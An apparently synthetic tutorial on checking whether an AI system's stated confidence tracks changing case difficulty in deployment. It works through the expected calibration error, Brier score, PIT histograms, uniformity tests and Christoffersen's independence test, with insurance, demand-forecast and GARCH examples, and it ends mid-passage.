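# Testing whether an AI system's confidence follows changing difficulty during deployment

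## Confidence, difficulty and what average calibration hides

Many AI systems attach a probability to what they produce. A program that reads medical scans, for example, may label one "benign" with 80% confidence. A system is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. Statisticians developed much of the idea for weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers now use it to judge how far people can rely on a model's confidence. But calibration describes an average, so a system can be calibrated while giving the same confidence to easy and hard cases.

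In practice, the question arises for a deployment stream, the time-ordered sequence of a system's outputs in use, each paired with its outcome once it is known. For instance, an insurer's classifier sorts incoming claims by type and gives each label a probability of being correct. The outcome becomes known when a clerk handles the claim. A monitor estimates the probability that each action of an AI agent breaks a rule, and a human reviewer later decides whether it did. An electricity demand forecaster gives a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the values that tomorrow's demand might take, and the meter reading later shows the actual demand.

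Confidence is the probability a system gives that a particular answer is right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish it from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. The number to check is confidence for the classifier and spread for the demand forecaster, whose distribution should be wide on a day when demand is hard to predict and narrow on an ordinary day.

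Difficulty is harder to define, because researchers use the word for several different things. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the share of a group of language models that got a problem wrong. This captures difficulty for solvers in general, but a problem that most models get wrong may be easy for one of them. Another approach is to ask the models. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of tasks without solving them. Among all but the very hardest tasks, the ratings barely tracked how often the models succeeded. For a deployed system, the relevant difficulty is how likely that system is to be wrong on a given case, or how uncertain the outcome is. Nobody observes this directly, because each case yields a single outcome, and a right answer is compatible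 with both a 95% and a 65% chance of being right.

### Average calibration and the expected calibration error

A single case reveals little, so the usual checks pool many. Average calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over the whole stream. Its weakest form compares the mean of all the probabilities with the overall frequency of the event. *On Individual Risk* (2014), an essay on what a probability for a single person or event can mean, treats this as a minimal "sanity check" that a forecaster may pass with little skill, although failing it shows that the forecaster is clearly doing something wrong.

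A stricter version makes the comparison separately at each level of confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten inputs on which a model has confidence 0.7. If it classifies seven correctly, it is calibrated at that level; if it classifies four correctly, it is not. The expected calibration error, or ECE, turns this into one number for all levels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits it to Naeini and coauthors, who published it in 2015. The calculation sorts the n cases into M bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

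$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of cases in bin m and |B_m| is the number of cases in it. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to 60 cases and gets 48 of them right (80%), and assigns 60% confidence to another 40 cases and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

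The formula averages the cases in each bin before taking the gap between confidence and accuracy, so overconfident cases cancel underconfident ones with the same stated probability. It also has no term for time.

### A classifier that always gives 80%

Suppose a classifier gives every case a confidence of 80%. The cases alternate between easy blocks of 50, where it is right 95% of the time, and hard blocks of 50, where it is right 65% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, it gets 475 of the 500 easy cases and 325 of the 500 hard ones right, or 800 in total. Every case falls in the same bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero. (In a real run, luck would typically move overall accuracy by about one percentage point.) Yet the confidence is 15 points too low in easy blocks and 15 points too high in hard ones.

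The cost depends on how people use the confidence. Suppose the insurer accepts a label only when the confidence is above 75% and sends all other claims to a clerk. That threshold makes sense if a right label saves one unit of money and a wrong one costs three, because the expected gains and losses balance at 75%. With a constant confidence of 80%, the insurer accepts all 1,000 labels and gains 800 − 3 × 200 = 200 units. If the confidence had been 95% in easy blocks and 65% in hard ones, the insurer would have accepted only the 500 easy labels and gained 475 − 3 × 25 = 400 units. Accepting the hard labels therefore lost 200 units, half the gain from the easy ones. The insurer's accounts would not reveal this loss either, since 200 units is exactly the expected gain from 1,000 cases that each have a true 80% chance of being right.

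Statisticians have long known that a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates between rain and no rain. A forecaster who gives 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, but so is one who gives 50% every day. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out that some randomised strategies achieve calibration without any knowledge of the process behind the data. Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. They split it into a calibration score and a refinement score, which is the variance of outcomes among cases that received the same forecast. Good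 forecasters keep the refinement score low by giving different forecasts to different kinds of day.

The Brier score separates the constant classifier, which scores 0.16, from one that gives 95% and 65% confidence in the right blocks, which scores 0.1375. But a faultless system would also score 0.16 on a stream where every case really has an 80% chance of being classified correctly. The score shows which of two systems is better on the same stream, but an operator who has only one system and sees 0.16 cannot tell whether its confidence fails to follow difficulty or the cases were all equally difficult.

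*On Individual Risk* describes a more direct check, testing calibration on a subset of cases chosen without looking at the outcomes. The 50% forecaster fails at once when tested only on odd days, because it rains on all of them, and the 80% classifier fails by 15 points when tested only on hard blocks. This works well if somebody knows which blocks are hard. In deployment often nobody does, so the evidence has to come from the order in which outcomes arrive. Tests on PIT values (numbers recording where each outcome fell in the system's forecast) can use that order.

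### Three faults that need different remedies

"The confidence is off" can describe quite different situations. The table gives a pure example of each, with equal numbers of easy and hard cases.

| Situation | Confidence, easy / hard | Accuracy, easy / hard | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is wrong on average | 95% / 75% | 85% / 65% | 10 points |
| Confidence does not respond to difficulty | 80% / 80% | 95% / 65% | 0 |
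| Accuracy changes and confidence follows | 95% / 65% | 95% / 65% | 0 |

A system whose confidence is wrong on average is the easiest to repair. Its operator can replace each stated probability with how often the system was right when it gave that probability, so that 95% becomes 85% and 75% becomes 65%. This repair doesn't help a system whose confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, because it is right 80% of the time when it says 80%, so the correction changes nothing. That system needs to get new information about its cases or use information it already has.

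When accuracy falls on hard cases and confidence falls with it, the system has a performance problem, but its confidence is still correct. An alarm based on accuracy alone would go off in every hard block, even though anyone using a 75% confidence threshold is protected. The main concern from here on is confidence that doesn't respond to difficulty, which the ECE doesn't detect and a simple recalibration doesn't fix.

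In real systems, confidence tends to follow difficulty only partly, and average confidence is often wrong too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models had an average confidence of 34.2% and an accuracy of 9.6% on the hardest questions of one test, compared with 80.5% and 92.0% on the easiest. Confidence can also fall when accuracy rises. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with one acceptable answer to questions with six. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its stated confidence fell from 94.8% to 92.3%.

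### What the system could have known

Whether a constant 80% is a fault depends on what information the classifier had. An information set is everything a forecaster could have used when making a forecast, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) takes to include data, expertise, theories and assumptions. An ideal forecast is the true distribution of the outcome given a stated information set, so two very different forecasts can both be ideal if their information sets differ. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity varies around a centre that itself moves at random. The ideal forecast for someone who knows the centre is a bell curve around it with variance 1, while for someone who knows only the long-run pattern it is a wider bell curve in a fixed place, with variance 2.

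The same is true of the classifier. If nothing available to it separates easy cases from hard ones, the ideal forecast is 80% for every case. If, for example, hard claims come with blurred scans and the classifier receives the scans, the ideal forecast is 95% for clear scans and 65% for blurred ones, which lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves the general rule that a larger information set improves the ideal forecast unless the extra information leaves it unchanged.

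Past outcomes also belong to the information set if they arrive in time. Suppose a forecaster knows that a new block has just begun and thinks it equally likely to be easy or hard. Ten right answers in a row are (0.95/0.65)¹⁰ ≈ 44 times as probable in an easy block as in a hard one. The ideal confidence for the eleventh case is then about 94%, even if the case itself gives no sign of its difficulty. An operator who objects that a system's confidence ignores difficulty should therefore be able to name the information that the system ignored. It is fair to expect the system to use recent results if the clerk's verdicts come back within the hour, but not if they take six months.

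### Hypothesis tests, p-values and autocorrelation

A hypothesis test helps tell a real pattern in a stream from a run of luck. It starts from an assumption about how the data arose and measures how unusual the data would be if that assumption were true. For the classifier, the assumption might be that it has an 80% chance of getting each case right, independently of the others. A block of 50 cases should then contain about 40 right answers. Suppose one contains 32. The p-value is the probability, under the assumption, of a result at least as far from the expected one as the result that occurred. Here that means 32 or fewer right answers, or 48 or more, and the probability is about 0.008. An analyst who had set a cut-off of 0.05 beforehand would reject the assumption, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

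*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways of misreading such results, and a few apply to deployed systems. A p-value of 0.008 does not mean that the assumption has a 0.8% chance of being true. It also does not show which part of the assumption failed, since the accuracy may have been below 80% or the cases may not have been independent. The p-value loses its usual meaning if the analyst picked out the worst block after seeing the results. Even if the assumption holds for all of 20 blocks, there is about a 14% chance that at least one gives a p-value this small.

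A large p-value is just as easy to misread. On the full stream of 1,000 cases, the same test gives a p-value of 1, the largest possible, because 800 answers are right and the assumption predicts 800. But the assumption is false for every case in the stream. A test can detect only departures that affect the quantity it measures, and the total number of right answers is the same whether the classifier's accuracy is steady or alternates.

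Autocorrelation does differ. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far two quantities rise and fall together. Penn State's *Topic 2*, a course page on time series, defines the autocorrelation at lag k as the correlation between values k time periods apart. Each right answer from the alternating classifier counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. Neighbouring cases nearly always share a block, so the case after a right answer is slightly more likely to be right too, and the autocorrelation at lag 1 is about 0.135. At lag 50, every pair has one easy case and one hard one, and the autocorrelation is about −0.14. Shuffling the same 1,000 cases brings the autocorrelation close to zero at every lag but does not change the ECE.

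## The probability integral transform and the test for uniformity

An electricity demand forecaster issues a new distribution every day, and each day brings only one meter reading to compare it with. To pool the days, an analyst has to put the readings on a common scale. The probability integral transform (PIT) does this by replacing each outcome with the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than that outcome. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and y is the outcome that occurred, the PIT value is

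$$u = F(y)$$

For a normal forecast (a bell curve), we subtract the forecast mean from the outcome and divide by the forecast standard deviation to get z. We then look up the probability that a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assigns to values at or below z.

| Day | Forecast mean (MW) | Forecast standard deviation (MW) | Actual demand (MW) | z | PIT value u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
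| Monday | 500 | 20 | 510 | 0.5 | 0.691 |
| Tuesday | 520 | 40 | 460 | −1.5 | 0.067 |
| Wednesday | 480 | 10 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.977 |

Tuesday's error was three times as large as Wednesday's, but Wednesday's PIT value is more extreme because Wednesday's forecast was a quarter as wide.

Now suppose that the forecast is right, so that the outcome Y really has the distribution F, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Write F⁻¹(p) for the value that the outcome has probability p of not exceeding. Then for any p between 0 and 1,

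$$P(U \le p) = P(F(Y) \le p) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(p)) = F(F^{-1}(p)) = p$$

A quantity that falls at or below p with probability p, for every p from 0 to 1, is uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to land in any two intervals of the same length between 0 and 1. The argument holds for any continuous F, so PIT values from narrow and wide forecasts can go into one histogram. Yes-or-no outcomes have discontinuous distributions, so they need a randomised version of the PIT.

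### From Rosenblatt to density forecasts

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces the transform back at least to Pearson in 1933, although most writers cite Rosenblatt's 1952 note, *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*. Rosenblatt dealt with several quantities at once. He transformed the first using its distribution function, and each later one using its distribution function given all the earlier ones. The resulting values are uniform, and they are independent because each is uniform whatever the earlier quantities turned out to be. Rosenblatt also proposed testing the transformed values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared tests described below.

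If the quantities are demand on successive days, each of these conditional distributions is a forecast based on the record so far. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, built a theory of statistics around this setting and called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* gives the theory's central principle, that a forecasting system should be assessed only on the forecasts it delivered for the outcomes that occurred. How the system works and what it would have forecast in other circumstances are irrelevant. This suits an operator who has a log of an AI system's forecasts and the outcomes but cannot inspect its workings. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, credit Dawid with suggesting uniform PIT values as a criterion for good forecasts.

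Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) popularized the criterion in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. They reasoned that no ranking of wrong forecasts suits every user, because users who weigh errors differently may disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Every user, though, does at least as well with the true distribution as with any other, so it makes sense to ask whether the forecasts are right. Nobody observes the true distribution, but if each forecast is the true distribution given the past, the PIT values must be independent and uniform, and anyone with the log can check both properties.

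Diebold and colleagues recommended checking them separately, because a joint test that rejects does not show which of the two failed.

### How the histogram gets its shape

Sorting PIT values into equal bins gives a histogram that should be flat apart from chance variation. The height it tends towards at any point is a ratio of two densities (a density is the height of a distribution's curve):

$$\text{height at } u = \frac{g(y)}{f(y)}, \qquad y = F^{-1}(u)$$

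Here f is the forecast density and g is the true density. The histogram is high where outcomes are more common than the forecast implied and low where they are rarer. The table shows this for three faulty demand forecasts, where both the forecast and true distributions are normal.

| Fault | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too confident: standard deviation stated as 20 MW, really 30 | 28.7% | 14.6% | 13.4% | 14.6% | 28.7% |
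| Not confident enough: stated as 30 MW, really 20 | 10.3% | 24.9% | 29.6% | 24.9% | 10.3% |
| Biased: forecast mean 10 MW too low, standard deviation correctly stated as 20 | 9.0% | 13.6% | 17.7% | 23.1% | 36.6% |

A forecast that is too narrow puts too much probability near its centre and too little in its tails. Outcomes therefore land in the tails more often than forecast, and the histogram is U-shaped. A forecast that is too wide has the opposite effect and produces a hump. When the forecast mean is too low, outcomes fall too often in the upper part of the forecast, so the histogram slopes upwards. A mean that is too high makes it slope downwards.

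Inferring a fault from the histogram's shape is less certain than predicting the shape from the fault. Gneiting and colleagues say only that U shapes "often" come from forecasts that are too narrow. In one of their examples, the forecaster states the right spread but puts the centre one standard deviation too high half of the time and one too low the other half. Each half alone would give a slope, but together they give a U, with about 20% of PIT values in the lowest tenth and 20% in the highest. Shapes can also combine. When Diebold and colleagues applied a fixed normal forecast to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, they got a "butterfly", with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end, because very small and very large returns are both more common than a normal distribution predicts.

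Chance alone makes the histogram somewhat uneven. In a year of daily forecasts, each fifth of the histogram should contain 73 of the 365 values on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.6, so counts between 58 and 88 are unremarkable. Diebold and colleagues drew such bands on their histograms for each bin separately. With many bins, though, at least one count will quite often fall outside its band by chance, so a single verdict requires a test of all the values together.

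### Three tests of uniformity

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares, at every level p, the share of PIT values at or below p with p itself. Its statistic D is the largest gap. For the three days above, the largest gap comes just below 0.691, where one value out of three (0.333) has appeared, so D ≈ 0.36. The test rejects uniformity at level α if D exceeds approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

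At the usual 5% level, the large-sample formula for the critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gives approximately 0.78 for three cases and 0.071 for 365, so three days can hardly establish anything.

The statistic is more sensitive to bias than to a wrong spread. In the biased example, the gap grows to 0.20 at the middle of the scale. In the overconfident example, the surplus of low values opens a gap of 0.10, but the shortage of middle values closes it by p = 0.5. A year of data would normally reveal either fault. With 100 cases, the limit rises to 0.136, and the test would often fail to reject the overconfident forecasts.

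Pearson's chi-squared test takes the difference between the observed and expected count in each histogram bin, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. A year of the overconfident forecasts would typically give counts of about 105, 53, 49, 53 and 105 where 73 are expected in each bin, which makes the statistic (32² + 20² + 24² + 20² + 32²)/73 ≈ 46.9. The 5% limit for five bins is 9.5. Even with 100 cases the statistic would average about 17, so the chi-squared test is clearly the better of the two here.

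The statistic ignores the order of the bins, so rearranging the same five counts into a slope, or into no pattern, would still give 46.9. Some statisticians have therefore split it into components, each aimed at a particular kind of departure, such as a shift or a change in spread. *The properties of some goodness-of-fit tests* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2002) showed that these component tests apply less generally than their originator had claimed, although they remain valid when all bins are equally likely, as they are for a PIT histogram with equal bins. The statistic also depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, and it ignores differences within a bin.

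The Anderson–Darling test uses the same gaps as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, but it squares them, gives extra weight to those near 0 and 1, and adds them up over the whole scale. With the PIT values sorted from u₁ (the smallest) to u_N, the statistic is

$$A^2 = -N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2i-1)\bigl[\ln u_i + \ln(1-u_{N+1-i})\bigr]$$

and the 5% limit is about 2.5. The three days give 0.86. Suppose that Wednesday's demand had been 523 MW instead of 500. The forecast put the chance of demand that high at less than one in 100,000. The Anderson–Darling statistic jumps to 3.45 and rejects uniformity on the strength of three cases, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic stays at exactly 0.36, because its largest gap lies elsewhere. For anyone worried about rare, extreme errors, this is a strong reason to prefer Anderson–Darling.

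Anderson–Darling also seems to be the better general choice. *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts* (Noceti, Smith and Hodges, 2003) compared the power of five statistics, meaning how often each rejects forecasts that are wrong. It tested them on errors in the mean, the variance, the skewness (lopsidedness) and the kurtosis (roughly, the heaviness of the tails). Kolmogorov–Smirnov had the lowest power of the five, and Anderson–Darling always had higher power than it did. Kolmogorov–Smirnov remains popular partly because analysts can draw its simple limit as a band on a graph.

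The usual limits for all three tests assume that the PIT values are independent. When they are not, the false-alarm rate can be far from 5%. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, studied PIT values that come from refitting a model once for each observation, leaving that observation out. Because the fits share nearly all their data, the values are dependent, and standard tests reject too rarely. In a deployment stream, dependence more often appears as runs of similar values, which can make the tests reject too often because 365 values that move together carry less information than 365 independent ones.

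### The folded PIT and interval coverage

Many users of a forecast never look at the whole distribution. They use an interval, such as the central 90% interval, which leaves 5% of the forecast probability on each side, and want to know whether it contains 90% of outcomes. A small change to the PIT answers this for all intervals at once. The folded PIT is

$$v = |2u - 1|$$

The value v is 0 when the outcome falls at the forecast median and approaches 1 when the outcome is far out in either tail. The outcome falls inside the central interval that has forecast probability λ exactly when u is between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2, which is the same as v ≤ λ. If u is uniform, it falls in that range with probability λ, so v is uniform too.

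The three days have folded values of 0.383, 0.866 and 0.954. Monday's outcome was inside its 50% interval, Tuesday's was inside the 90% interval but outside the 80% one, and Wednesday's was just outside the 95% interval. Over a longer record, the share of folded values at or below 0.9 equals the share of outcomes inside their 90% intervals, which is called the coverage of the 90% interval. A coverage curve plots the coverage at each level against λ, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the folded values checks the whole curve.

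Folding also makes that test more sensitive to a wrong spread. In the overconfident example, the surpluses at the two ends of the scale combine at the top, and the largest gap grows from 0.10 to 0.19. That forecaster's 90% interval contains only 73% of outcomes.

### Rejecting overconfidence and accepting caution

In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) argues that a two-sided test is wrong for a robot near a cliff edge because it treats intervals that are too wide as just as bad as intervals that are too narrow. Narrow intervals understate the risk, while wide ones only make the robot slower or more cautious. Valentin's one-sided test therefore checks only for coverage that is too low. Its statistic is the largest value of λ minus actual coverage along the coverage curve, and its limit is √(ln(1/α)/(2N)). For 365 cases at the 5% level, the limit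 is about 0.064, slightly below the two-sided limit.

If a forecaster fails, Valentin's remedy is to widen all its distributions until it passes. This makes the forecasts more cautious and less informative. It also doesn't make the spread follow difficulty, because it widens the distributions for easy and hard days equally.

Because folding discards the direction of each error, the test misses small biases, though it can still detect large ones. Valentin describes it more broadly as "effectively blind to bias" and considers this a deliberate choice for cases where only the width of the intervals matters. The table gives the largest gaps that four faults produce before any sampling noise.

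| Fault | Gap in raw PIT (two-sided limit 0.071) | Coverage shortfall in folded PIT (one-sided limit 0.064) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation stated as 20 MW, really 30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation stated as 30 MW, really 20 | 0.10 | none |
| Mean 5 MW too low, standard deviation 20 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Mean 20 MW too low, standard deviation 20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The one-sided test does reject when the mean is off by a full standard deviation, because so many outcomes then fall outside the intervals. The 5 MW error nearly always passes, and the 90% interval still contains 89% of outcomes. But a grid operator who buys enough power to meet the forecast's 95th percentile will run short on 8% of days instead of the expected 5%. Folding is reasonable when errors in both directions are equally harmful. Otherwise, the operator also needs the raw PIT.

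The two readings give different results in Valentin's weather example, where a simple model forecast each day's maximum temperature at one station in 2016 from the previous 30 days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the raw PIT values rejected uniformity with a p-value of 0.001, while the one-sided folded test passed. Valentin attributes the rejection to a small bias in the forecast mean, but a constant bias can't be the whole explanation. With 365 cases, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 0.10, which would take a bias of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.8°C. Yet the average forecast matched the average temperature to a tenth of a degree. Skewed errors, with many small misses in one direction and a few large ones in the other, would fit both facts. Correcting the mean would not fix them, because the fault would be in the shape of the forecast.

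A second weakness matters more for safety. The one-sided test allows the same shortfall at every level, so with 365 cases a 95% interval that contained only 89% of outcomes could pass. That would be 40 misses in a year instead of about 18, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. On the weather data, a separate test of 18 coverage levels, corrected for multiple testing, rejected the forecaster that the folded test had passed, and the failures were at the high levels. Valentin regards those shortfalls as too small to matter in operation. Anyone who relies on the 95% interval in particular should test it directly.

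### A tolerance for errors too small to matter

No real forecast is exactly right, and with enough data any test of exact uniformity will reject it. Valentin shows that if the stated standard deviation is too small by a fraction ε, a standardised test statistic grows roughly as ε√(2N), where N is the number of cases. With a 1% error, the statistic reaches 2, about the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level, after some 20,000 cases. A busy classifier or monitor can produce that many in a day, and hardly anyone would withdraw a system over a 1% error.

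The solution is to decide in advance how much error is acceptable. Valentin adds a tolerance to the limit, so that a forecaster passes if its coverage is never below

$$\lambda - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}} - \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

at any level λ. Typical tolerances are between 0.01 and 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.02, the allowed shortfall is 0.084 for 365 cases and 0.024 for 100,000, so in a large sample the engineer's tolerance sets the standard and sampling noise hardly matters. A forecaster whose true coverage is at most 2 points short at every level still has no more than a 5% chance of failing.

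The rule is lenient in small samples. With 20 cases, the allowed shortfall is 0.29, and the forecaster who states 20 MW when the truth is 30 would pass more often than not. A pass means only that the data do not show a shortfall larger than the tolerance. An operator who wants positive evidence that coverage is adequate must also set a minimum number of cases.

### A flat histogram from a forecast that never changes

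No test of uniformity, whatever its statistic, can show how much of the available information a forecaster used. Suppose a forecaster ignores current conditions and issues the same distribution F every day, the long-run distribution of outcomes. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Over the long run, Y has exactly the distribution F, so the proof at the start of this section applies and the PIT values are uniform. In the terms used earlier, this is the ideal forecast for someone with no information about the day at hand, and Gneiting and Resin prove that an ideal forecast has uniform PIT values whatever its information set.

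Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 cases of the earlier example with a moving centre, in which one forecaster knows the centre and the other knows only the long-run pattern. Both histograms were essentially flat, and the 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes. But the uninformed forecaster's intervals were 41% wider on average, and it scored 0.78 against the informed forecaster's 0.56 on a measure that generalises the Brier score to whole distributions (lower is better). The fixed forecast in Diebold and colleagues' 1998 simulation also had an almost perfect histogram.

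The demand forecaster can fail in the same way as the classifier that always gives 80%. Suppose demand varies around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 10 MW on ordinary days and 30 MW on unsettled days, and both kinds of day are equally common. The forecaster always issues an even mixture of the two bell curves. Its 50% interval contains 50% of outcomes overall, but 72% on ordinary days and 28% on unsettled ones. Its 90% interval contains nearly every outcome on ordinary days and only 80% on unsettled ones. Ordinary days produce too many central PIT values and unsettled days too few, and these errors cancel exactly in the combined histogram. If unsettled days come in spells, the extreme PIT values do too, but the histogram does not record their order.

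## Testing for independence over time

If extreme PIT values cluster in time, yesterday's value helps predict today's. Tests of independence check for this predictability, and they rely on a theorem about the PIT values of a forecaster whose predicted distributions are always correct.

### The independence theorem

Before each outcome y_t arrives, the forecaster issues a density f_t for it. The true density of y_t given all earlier outcomes is g_t. Diebold and colleagues proved that if f_t = g_t for every t, the PIT values u₁, …, u_N are independent and uniform.

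The proof starts from the joint density of the outcomes, which is the product g₁(y₁) g₂(y₂) … g_N(y_N). The next step is to change variables from outcomes to PIT values. Each u_t depends on y_t and, through the forecast, on earlier outcomes, but never on later ones. The matrix of derivatives of the PIT values with respect to the outcomes is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The entry for case t is f_t(y_t), because the slope of a cumulative distribution is its density. Dividing the joint density by this determinant gives the joint density of the PIT values:

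$$q(u_1,\dots,u_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{g_t(y_t)}{f_t(y_t)}$$

Each factor is the ratio that set the height of the histogram in the previous section. If every forecast is right, every factor is 1, so their product is also 1. A joint density of 1 everywhere is the density of N independent uniform values, which completes the proof.

A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day has uniform PIT values but doesn't meet the theorem's condition, which is that each forecast must be the true distribution given all earlier outcomes. Those outcomes may show that an unsettled spell has begun. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the forecaster may also use other variables, as long as the information set includes past outcomes. The forecaster must also know the previous outcome before issuing the next forecast, which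 is not the case for forecasts several steps ahead.

### Misses that cluster

*Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) makes a similar argument about intervals. Most earlier work had checked only whether, say, a 90% interval contained 90% of outcomes. Christoffersen requires the chance of a miss to be 10% every time, whatever happened before, so hits and misses should look like independent tosses of a coin that lands on "miss" 10% of the time. The theorem about PIT values covers intervals at all levels at once, since independent uniform PIT values imply this pattern for each level, with the corresponding miss rate.

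Clustering matters because a user who could recover from losses spread over time may not recover from the same losses close together. Malecka (2021) makes this point about banks, where a run of unexpectedly large losses raises the risk of bankruptcy, and describes Christoffersen's test as the industry standard.

The test asks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss. Let n_ij be the number of times that state i is followed by state j, where 1 stands for a miss and 0 for a hit. Let p_ij be the share of cases in state i that are followed by j, and p_j the share of all these cases followed by j. The statistic is

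$$LR = 2\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_j}$$

and the 5% limit is 3.84.

Suppose the demand forecaster's ordinary and unsettled days, with standard deviations of 10 and 30 MW, alternate in spells of 50 days. The 90% interval of the unchanging mixture forecast misses almost no outcomes on ordinary days and 20% on unsettled ones. Over 1,000 days it typically misses 100 times, as it should. But about 20 of those misses come the day after another miss, when independence would produce only 10. The other typical counts are 80 misses after a hit, 80 hits after a miss and 819 hits after a hit. The four counts give a statistic of 10.1, so the test rejects independence.

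Christoffersen's test has two weaknesses. First, it compares each case only with the one before it. If only the first hour of each day is hard to predict, for example, misses in an hourly stream tend to come a day apart and are rarely consecutive. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the test inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, and they use a regression-based test instead. Second, Christoffersen's test reduces each outcome to a hit or a miss, which discards most of the information in a PIT value.

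### Four forecasts of a volatile series

To see whether PIT values would reveal changing volatility, Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values that resemble daily returns on a financial asset. The variance h_t of each value depended on the previous value and the previous variance:

$$h_t = 0.01 + 0.13\,y_{t-1}^2 + 0.86\,h_{t-1}$$

Economists call this a GARCH model. A large movement in either direction raises the variance of the next value. Because the two weights sum to 0.99, a burst of volatility takes about 69 steps to fade by half. The random draws came from a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The forecasts were fitted on the first 4,000 values and tested on the other 4,000.

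The paper compares four forecasts by plotting histograms and the autocorrelations of the PIT values and of the second, third and fourth powers of their deviations from the mean. Autocorrelation in the PIT values suggests that a forecaster has missed movements in the mean, while autocorrelation in the squared deviations suggests missed changes in spread.

| Forecast | Histogram | Autocorrelation of squared deviations |
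|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1, never changing | Butterfly | Strong |
| Long-run distribution of the first half, never changing | Almost perfect | Strong |
| GARCH with a normal shape | Slight peaks at both ends and a hump in the middle | No evidence |
| GARCH with a t-distribution (the correct model) | No fault | No evidence |

The second and third forecasts are the most informative because each failed only one test. The fixed long-run forecast had the right overall shape but did not adjust to changes in volatility, so it failed on independence. The normal GARCH forecast followed volatility but had the wrong shape, so it failed on uniformity. Its fitted weights, 0.12 and 0.86, were still close to the true ones.

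The 1997 version of the paper warned that PIT values might be dependent even when a forecaster gets the variance right and only the shape wrong. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with an Application to Stock Market Returns* (de Raaij and Raunig, 2002) contains a result that suggests this isn't a concern for GARCH models. In these models, each outcome is a mean plus a standard deviation times an independent draw. If the forecaster gets the mean and standard deviation right, the PIT value depends only on the draw, so it is independent of earlier values whatever shape the forecaster assumed.

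Diebold and colleagues then fitted models to 4,133 daily S&P 500 returns from July 1962 to December 1978 and tested them on 4,298 returns from January 1979 to December 1995. The fixed normal forecast, whose butterfly-shaped histogram the previous section described, also had strongly autocorrelated squared deviations. A GARCH model with a normal shape removed all visible autocorrelation, but its histogram was still slightly butterfly-shaped. Changing the shape to a t-distribution improved the histogram a little more, and there was still no visible autocorrelation. Volatility in a real market was therefore predictable enough for a fairly simple model to account for the dependence.

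### Two levels of difficulty

The demand example is simple enough to show exactly how much autocorrelation changing difficulty produces. Measure demand from its mean in units of 20 MW. Outcomes are then normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in easy blocks of 50 cases and 1.5 in hard blocks of 50. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, the PIT value of an outcome y is

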